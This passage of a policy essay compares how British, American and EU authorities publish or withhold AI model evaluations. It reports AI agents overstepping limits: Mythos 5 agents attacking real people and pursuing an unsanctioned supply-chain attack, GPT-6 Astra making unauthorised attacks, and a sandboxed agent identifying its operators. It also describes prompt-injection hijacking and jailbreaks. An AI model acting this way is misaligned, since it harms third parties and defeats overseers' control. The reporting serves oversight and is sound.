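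Careful readers can also find mistakes, because the institutes gave the number of puzzles along with the percentages. The o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary of the cyber findings and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%. But 36% doesn't match a whole number of the 13 apprentice puzzles, since solving four would give 31% and solving five would give 38%. Perhaps AISI left out some puzzles that o1 could not attempt for technical reasons.

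The upgraded Sonnet's apprentice score also changed, from 36% of 14 puzzles in November to 46% of 13 in December, and the December account of AISI's method doesn't comment on the change. None of this affects the main finding that o1 was about as good at hacking as the best existing models. But it does show that a gap of ten percentage points on a test this small is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

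AISI's 2026 reports are harder for outsiders to check. Only a select group could use Mythos Preview, and AISI had built the simulated networks itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* compiled all the public evidence on the model to try to settle whether Anthropic had exaggerated, which is about as much as a research organisation can do without access. The Astra tests needed a version with its cyber safeguards off, which OpenAI does not offer to ordinary customers. AISI now names more models than it did, but readers have to take more of what it reports about them on trust. AISI could partly remedy this by giving another tester, such as CAISI, the same access and publishing both sets of results, as the institutes did in 2024.

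### The incident in AISI's own tests

In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. A follow-up post on 1 October covered its security changes, and another on 23 October identified the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and examined why it had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

AISI had been publishing research about its own platform, so outsiders could put the incident in context. In April it had placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July AISI published an exercise in which it had used advanced models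 to look for configuration errors on the platform. These earlier findings were not necessarily related to what went wrong in August, but a member of Parliament could now ask what AISI changed after April, and AISI would have to answer from its own published record.

The disclosure is more credible because it was damaging to AISI, which depends on developers trusting it with their most capable models. But AISI may not have had much choice. The people and organisations affected could have made the incident public themselves, and a cover-up would have done far more harm than the report.

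AISI also investigated its own failure and wrote every account of it in the series. The follow-up post of 1 October is about the security of AISI's test environment, while the one of 23 October has "alignment failures" in its title and concentrates on the behaviour of Anthropic's model. Both could well be right, but AISI has an interest in how much of the blame falls on the model, and only someone with access to the agents' logs could say whether it has divided the blame fairly. An outside auditor with that access would be the equivalent of GAO's check on the Fed's loss estimates.

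## What the United States has published about AI models, and what it withholds

The UK has moved towards naming the American models it tests, while the US government has moved away from doing so. Since the start of 2025, the US testing centre, CAISI, has published six assessments that name the model tested, and all six are about Chinese models.

### The six assessments

| Published | Model | Main finding |
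|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
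| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber attacks, far behind the best US models |

The sixth assessment covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications.

For the first report, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for a similar level of performance.

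The differences in security were much larger. In a simulated environment, CAISI gave agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

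The 8% is the rate for only one common technique, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The comparison is good evidence that American safeguards are harder to get round with off-the-shelf methods, but it doesn't show that they would stop a determined attacker.

The December report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, included a full table of scores, so readers could check CAISI's summary against it. CAISI found that the model lagged behind the leading American models. It scored below GPT-5 on every software engineering and cyber benchmark in the table. But on SMT 2025, a mathematics benchmark, it scored 93.1%, the highest of the seven models in the table (GPT-5 scored 91.8%). CAISI also tested for censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

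DeepSeek described its V4 Pro model as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI also concluded that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the gap was roughly constant on an independent index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

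The two indexes may disagree simply because they are built from different tasks, which can easily produce different trends. CAISI's next report also makes it seem less likely that it was exaggerating the American lead. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was only about six months older, and its cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

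The findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyber attacks, and the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American reference models did. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

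### What CAISI tests in private

These reports cover a small part of the centre's work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026, states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models. By then the centre had published at most five named reports, counting two joint reports with the UK in 2024, so at least seven in eight of its evaluations had stayed private.

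The share withheld may be higher. The release seems to count only tests done under agreements with developers, which would exclude the Chinese models. In that case, the public had seen results from two of more than 40 tests, or about one in twenty. AISI had named roughly a quarter of the models it had tested by the end of 2025.

Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since CAISI can hardly publish a report on a model that its developer has not announced. But many of the 40 evaluations must concern models that people now use. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other parts of government may take part in the tests. The release lists better products and a clearer understanding within government among the benefits of the agreements, but it doesn't mention reports to the public.

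No named report since December 2024 has an American model as its main subject. American models appear in the later ones only for comparison.

One explanation is that CAISI gets access to most leading American models through voluntary agreements, which could limit what it may publish. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for both of its 2025 reports and never gave it a report of its own.

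President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to research and "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), according to NIST's summary. The plan also asks CAISI to assess the capabilities of American systems, but the summary mentions publication only for the Chinese ones. CAISI was therefore following the plan when it published evaluations of Chinese models.

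### The June order and the reported halt

The White House had clashed with CAISI before telling it to stop publishing. In April 2026 it removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that some people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the press release about the new testing agreements disappeared from the government's website.

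On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. It asks developers to submit their models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, and it gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for the tests.

About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said many agencies were working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. According to the same story, White House officials had also ordered the removal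 of the May press release.

The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A national security memo from the same week left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. CAISI kept testing models for the government in private.

That private work seems to have had little effect on the government's most drastic decision about an American model. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. Transformer found that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the decision came from a contest for influence among the president's advisers. The government published no evaluation to support the restriction,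 so outsiders could not judge whether the model's capabilities justified it or whether CAISI's findings contradicted it.

### The framework

Officials finished the testing framework on time, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, for which the framework was written, had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August.

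Five Democratic senators had written to the administration the day before that briefing. They asked for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) set out the group's case that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress. This description fits the restrictions on Anthropic's models better than the framework, which is formally voluntary. But a developer that had seen the government restrict Anthropic might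 not feel free to refuse.

In September the two sides reached an agreement, which the administration did not honour, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it would withhold everything it had found, which came to 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the government's index of them:

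- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority.
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have access to a model before its release.

The index shows that the government has been deciding, or at least approving, who gets early access to new models. The public does not know who gets this access or the criteria for choosing them. The latest of these messages is dated 17 September, about six weeks after the framework was put in place.

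Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much the industry had influenced the framework.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

CAISI kept publishing assessments of AI models after the administration reportedly stopped them in June. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July and that of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and the GLM-5.3 assessment must have come out after 14 August. Half of its named assessments since the start of 2025 appeared after the reported halt. The belief that the centre had stopped was nevertheless widespread. Transformer reported the halt in July, members of Congress were asking about it in August, and AP reported on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

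All three concern Chinese open-weight models. The simplest explanation that fits the Journal's story is that the halt never applied to such models, or that officials soon exempted them. No official seems to have announced either. The halt was also supposed to last only while the government implemented the order, so it may have ended for some work but not all.

It is unclear what the halt changed. CAISI had published nothing focused on an American model for about 18 months before the June instruction, and it has published nothing of the kind since. The instruction may have stopped unfinished reports on American models, which would not appear in a list of publications. Or the dispute may only have drawn attention to a gap in publication that had begun much earlier.

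AP's wording is more accurate for the autumn. NIST's list of 24 November includes no assessment of a model newer than GLM-5.3. But about five months also passed between CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a gap of this length does not prove that anyone ordered it.

The centre has continued to publish guidance on testing methods. On 24 November, two weeks after the AP story, NIST asked in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI, which the centre adopted in its new name that autumn.) NIST's list also includes new advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

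Some results now reach the public through a private company. In October Scale AI, a firm that makes AI tests and training data, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they had identified that the information could be used for harm. Scale is a contractor to the industry as well as a partner of the government, so its findings don't carry the same authority as a government report, and outsiders cannot use them to judge CAISI's tests.

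The centre also lacks a permanent leader who could argue for publication. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and AP reported that the head of NIST was acting director.

### The administration's reasons and its critics' reasons

The administration's main reason for withholding information is national security. In its October letter, the government claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It argued that the trusted partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. The White House has also argued that tests related to national security may involve classified information.

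These are reasonable grounds for withholding test details or customers' names, but less convincing grounds for withholding the framework. A seven-page document is unlikely to contain many hacking tasks or weapons questions. It more probably covers which models qualify, who tests them and when, and the government could have published at least some of that. A White House spokesperson also suggested a broader preference for secrecy, saying that the administration would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

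Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defended the policy. It argued that the government has no settled test to hide, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the real use of the framework is to give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, knowledge that a government would want to keep to itself.

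This argument affects who the tests are for. If they are intelligence for the government, CAISI has no more reason to publish the results than a spy agency has to publish its reports. But if they are meant to inform buyers and the public, as crash tests are, unpublished results are nearly useless. CAISI was set up as a civilian agency that could share its findings, and analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

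The other worry within the administration is that testing could delay new models. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow releases, whoever ran it. This is an argument for quick tests, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the results, because a government can publish them after a model comes out, as AISI usually does.

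Some critics fear that the White House could alter CAISI's findings, while others care mainly about trust. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argued that the point of a government evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do. People can suspect favouritism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. The article accepted that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker, but said there was no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

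Others care about predictability. The five senators warned that companies and foreign governments might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones without warning. CAISI's public reports give the same customers reasons to avoid Chinese models, so if the senators are right, the two parts of U.S. policy work against each other.

Secrecy may also favour large companies. The firms that officials briefed know the rules, but others must decide whether to take part without seeing them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview.

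OpenAI, one of the largest firms CAISI tests, took its side in June, calling for the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the unit could carry out sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. This seems to count against the theory that firms avoid testers, but the Journal's account doesn't suggest that OpenAI asked for published results. A developer might well prefer a familiar technical office, whose advice nobody has to follow, to security officials who might delay a release.

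### Rivals in public, American firms in private

The US government now publishes test results for AI models from rival countries but withholds those for American companies' models. This affects how useful the published results are.

The 2009 stress test gained credibility partly because the Fed reported bad news about American banks. CAISI's reports do not provide similar evidence of its honesty, because the US government loses nothing by publishing bad news about a Chinese model. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, said it was "clear that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A sceptical reader in India or Brazil therefore has good reason to wonder whether the department would have released a report with the opposite message.

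CAISI seems fairly honest in the measurements it publishes. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had beaten GPT-5 on a mathematics test, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. It would probably have left these results out if it were simply making propaganda. The Kimi K3 results also carry AISI's name, so a second government backs them.

Accurate measurements can still mislead if a government publishes only some of them. In a hypothetical example, a hospital is choosing among ten American and ten Chinese models, and four in each group have weak safeguards. If the government publishes its findings only on the Chinese models, the hospital learns which four of those have weak safeguards but nothing about the American ones. If it assumes the American models passed, it may choose one without knowing that four in ten have weak safeguards.

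A more careful hospital would notice that it has clean reports on six Chinese models and on no American ones. If it cared only about safeguards, it should choose one of the six. So the policy misleads careless readers into favouring American firms, and gives careful readers a reason to prefer the best Chinese models. American developers' own system cards fill part of the gap, but a careful reader would want an outside check on those too.

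Comparisons with American models could also close some of the gap, but CAISI has made these less specific in at least one case. Both 2025 reports gave scores for named American models. The Kimi K3 assessment gives only a group average for the best American models, 76.2% on ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, described them as "top, unnamed US models". The assessment therefore doesn't show which American model is best at breaking into software, although the testers must know.

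In the same assessment, CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their capabilities, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted. They also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block attacks. The published scores show that the American models are much better at hacking, but they provide no evidence about how well those models' safeguards would have held in the same tests. The report therefore does not support the conclusion that the Chinese model is the more dangerous one.

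CAISI could correct most of this without revealing anything about an unreleased model. It could start with gpt-oss, which it can report on without OpenAI's permission, using the same form as its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. It could then do the same for closed American models some weeks after their release, leaving out the biological details. Developers might object, but they accepted public reports in 2024.

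The administration seems to be relying on private oversight instead. In the voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September, six technology companies promised to hire outside auditors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December, the companies are to have their auditors in place by the end of the year, and an independent committee that will judge whether they are keeping to the accord is to meet by 31 January 2027. It is unclear whether the public will see any of the auditors' findings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the AP story what role government testing would play if the largest companies set up their own systems and hired their own evaluators.

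For now, most published government findings on American models are British. Transformer noted in July that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. CAISI published nothing about the model then, and two months later NIST's list still had no report on it.

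## What the law says about publishing or withholding results

No law required AISI to publish its findings on GPT-6 Astra or CAISI to publish anything about the model. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, however, requires the Federal Reserve to test the largest banks and publish a summary of the results. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory and Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Covered Companies* (2012) put that requirement into practice.

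### What the bank rule requires

The Act also requires the banks to run their own stress tests, report to the Fed in a form it prescribes and publish a summary, according to the Federal Reserve's *Annual Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Banking Organizations With Total Consolidated Assets* (2012). Under the current rule in the eCFR, a regularly updated online edition of US federal regulations, the summary must break down projected losses by type of loan, give projected capital ratios and explain the main causes of any change in them, so a bank that announced only that it had passed would be breaking the rule.

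The duty on the Fed is less specific. The Act requires it to publish "a summary" of the results, which might allow it to publish only totals, without naming banks. The Fed has named each bank every year since 2012, but that may be due more to its own policy than to the Act.

The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption specifically for examination reports on banks and other financial institutions, so the Fed can publish a bank's projected losses without having to give its examiners' reports to anyone who asks. For AI, federal law neither requires a summary of test results to be published nor gives the testers' files special protection.

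### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office has stronger powers over AI developers than either AISI or CAISI. *Article 92* of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. The Office can also investigate EU-wide risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before doing either, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

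The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which should make it harder for the developer to collect the test questions and train its next model on them. Outside experts can run the tests for the Commission, but they have to declare their interests, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the past year.

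The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that refuse access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, enough to deter most developers from refusing access just to avoid an embarrassing test result.

### Could the AI Office publish what it finds?

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. Even when the Commission fines a developer, Article 101 requires it only to inform the member states' board "as appropriate".

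Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep confidential what they learn. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of this rule, lists trade secrets, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings among the things to protect. It says confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation". This is close to Prescott's argument that firms tell supervisors less when they expect the public to see the information. Unlike AISI, however, the Commission can fine a developer that supplies misleading information.

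A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 favours companies, because they can claim trade-secret protection with little evidence and the claim alone often obstructs access. The implementing regulation, adopted a year later, addresses part of this criticism. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a developer to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and to supply a redacted version. If the developer misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. The Commission can also disclose information that is secret if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The developer then has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission must give reasons and wait at least another week.

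This procedure covers only documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, but the Office can evaluate a model without opening proceedings. Article 78 still protects what the Office learns in such an evaluation, and the regulation gives no comparable procedure for deciding what the public may see.

A test score is also different from a document that the developer hands over. A model's architecture is plainly a business secret, but the success rate of a common jailbreak is not much of a secret once the model is on sale, since any customer can try it. The Office could therefore probably publish scores for a named model, as long as it left out what it had learned about the model's design. But a developer might argue that the scores were confidential because the Office had obtained them through privileged access, and nobody seems to have tested that argument in court.

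Journalists could also request the results under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access to documents. The Commission would have to refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justified the release.

EU law is more favourable to publication when it deals with finished products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires product safety authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting commercial secrecy. The European Commission's *Article 74* applies this regulation to AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. The AI Office supervises systems that companies build on their own models. If the duty to publish applies to this work, the Office may have a clearer obligation to warn people about a chatbot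 than about the model that runs it.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any model. Its first formal step was to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the Office sent some companies questions about safety, security and external evaluations, and sent a separate set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions.

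The press named two of the companies anyway. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on Euronews, reported that the Commission had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of recent security incidents inadequate and had asked both for more. The Commission had not found any breach of the Act at that point. Because so few companies build frontier models, withholding a name may not keep it secret for long. A developer that readers identify this way has no official finding to cite if it turns out to have done nothing wrong.

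The same report described a dispute over how early the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some experts thought it did not cover incidents during companies' internal tests. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. If the experts are right, the AI Office may be unable to compel companies to give it access to unreleased models, which is access that AISI has often obtained by asking.

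Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. ENISA got Astra about a week after its launch, but got Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic's announcement in April. It is doubtful that this was an early use of the AI Act's powers, as Clubic presented it, because Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before the Commission could enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission would not say whether the coming powers had influenced Anthropic.

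The AI Office has published work on methods. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent outside testers should be. As with CAISI's guidance on testing, a buyer can't learn anything about a particular model from it.

### What developers have to publish themselves

Laws and codes for AI have mostly followed the half of Dodd-Frank that covers what firms publish. They ask developers to publish summaries of their own assessments, while a public authority receives more sensitive material privately.

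| Rule | What the public gets | What only the authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | High-level summaries of risk assessments and safeguards | Full evaluation results on request; reports of serious incidents, first due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework; summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
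| Dodd-Frank, tests run by the banks | Projected losses, capital ratios and the main causes of change | A report to the Fed |

The EU code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show this another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models CAISI has assessed by name.

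The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a report on a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or safer. A developer could therefore follow the code without publishing any scores.

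The AI Office can ask for the detailed results, which developers have to keep for at least ten years. It could compare a developer's public summary with the full evaluation behind it, even without testing the model. If it reported publicly on whether the two matched, outsiders would know how far to trust the summaries without the Office having to reveal any dangerous details.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release the model. Smaller developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

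A "catastrophic" risk here is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A weakness that lets criminals send better phishing emails would usually fall outside the definition, although CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for a related problem.

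The California law does not require an outside audit. A developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to disclose their findings beyond what it includes in its own summary of results. OpenAI's system card for o1 took roughly this approach to the two governments' tests. A government test doesn't trigger publication either, because the law doesn't count giving someone a model to evaluate as a release.

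Developers may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. But they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This is better than what happened in the European stress test of 2010, when readers could only guess why some German banks had withheld their bond holdings.

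The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Published government results would make this rule easier to enforce, because the state's attorney general could compare them with the developer's claims. California does not test models itself, and it exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from its public records law.

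New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. According to the governor's announcement, the Act also creates an office to assess these developers and issue annual reports. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. If the reports discuss developers by name, New York's law will be closer than California's to the Fed's duty, although assessing a company's practices differs from testing its models.

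### Secrecy and disclosure in US federal law

The Freedom of Information Act covers only records that federal agencies already hold, so an agency does not have to produce a report because someone would like to read one. Three of its exemptions matter most for CAISI's unpublished evaluations, apart from the one for bank examinations:

- An agency can withhold properly classified information. The government has relied on national security in Protect Democracy's case over the testing framework.
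- It can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the government. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, so a promise of confidentiality in a testing agreement would help CAISI to refuse a request.
- It can withhold internal discussions that precede a decision, so that officials can give frank advice. The exemption is weaker for a finished report of facts than for an email about what to do with it.

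The second exemption is a poor fit for a score that CAISI measures itself, because courts have generally held that information the government produces does not come from an outside person. Details that the developer supplied for the test may qualify, and an evaluation report may contain both kinds of information. The Act requires agencies to release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a request for the scores alone would have a better chance than a request for the whole report.

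The exemptions also permit an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, prohibits federal employees from revealing a company's secrets without legal authority. Neither law would prevent CAISI from publishing a general finding about a released model's safeguards, so the main obstacles are probably the terms of its agreements and instructions from the White House.

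Congress could require publication. In September 2026 ten representatives from both parties wrote to House leaders asking them to advance laws on AI oversight and transparency. They argued that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They did not back a particular bill, and the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections.

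The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing compulsory without necessarily making the results public. As introduced, the bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. It would bar developers from deploying a system unless they took part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Some of the testing would be classified, and the developer would receive a formal report. Since a developer that refused the test could not deploy its system, such a bill would be the natural place for a duty to publish results, like the one the Fed has.

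### The UK's agreements

AISI has no statute of its own, so its reports on named models depend on government policy and its agreements with developers. The government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in February and July 2025. These are not legally binding, and they cover broad aims, such as using AI in public services, and continued cooperation with AISI. The detailed terms on which developers give AISI access to their models do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a developer may delay a report or veto the use of its name.

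AISI is part of a government department, so it is subject to the UK's Freedom of Information Act. The department can refuse requests on grounds such as national security, and it can withhold information that a developer gave it in confidence. As in the US, the confidentiality exemption covers information from someone else, so it is hard to apply to scores that AISI measured itself. The department could still argue that releasing the scores would harm the developer's commercial interests, but it would then have to weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure.

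Without a statute, AISI can change the form of its reports quickly. In 2024 it moved from code names to real names for models within six months, and it could go back just as quickly. A minister could stop AISI from naming models without Parliament's approval, and the public might first learn of the decision from a gap in AISI's index.

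## How firms respond when regulators name them

In May 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, started publicly naming far more of the firms it inspected. It told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 (or $45,000 in some regions). A site fined just above the cutoff was then much more likely to appear in the local newspaper than one fined just below it, although inspectors had judged their violations about equally serious.

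Unlike the bank stress tests, OSHA's rule lets researchers separate the effect of publication from the effect of the evaluation itself. Firms on both sides of the rule's cutoff were inspected, received the findings and paid nearly the same fine, so the main difference between them was publicity.

### One press release and 210 inspections

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the rule to study how other firms reacted. OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so he looked at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of a fined site, whose managers were the most likely to see the story. A press release about one site led to 73% fewer violations at these neighbours, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get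 the same improvement.

The 73% estimate adjusts for the fact that OSHA's offices did not always follow the rule. An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), gives the steps. Crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at the neighbours of sites just above the line than at the neighbours of sites just below it. If the extra press releases account for that whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per inspection. That is a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 at the neighbours of sites below the line.

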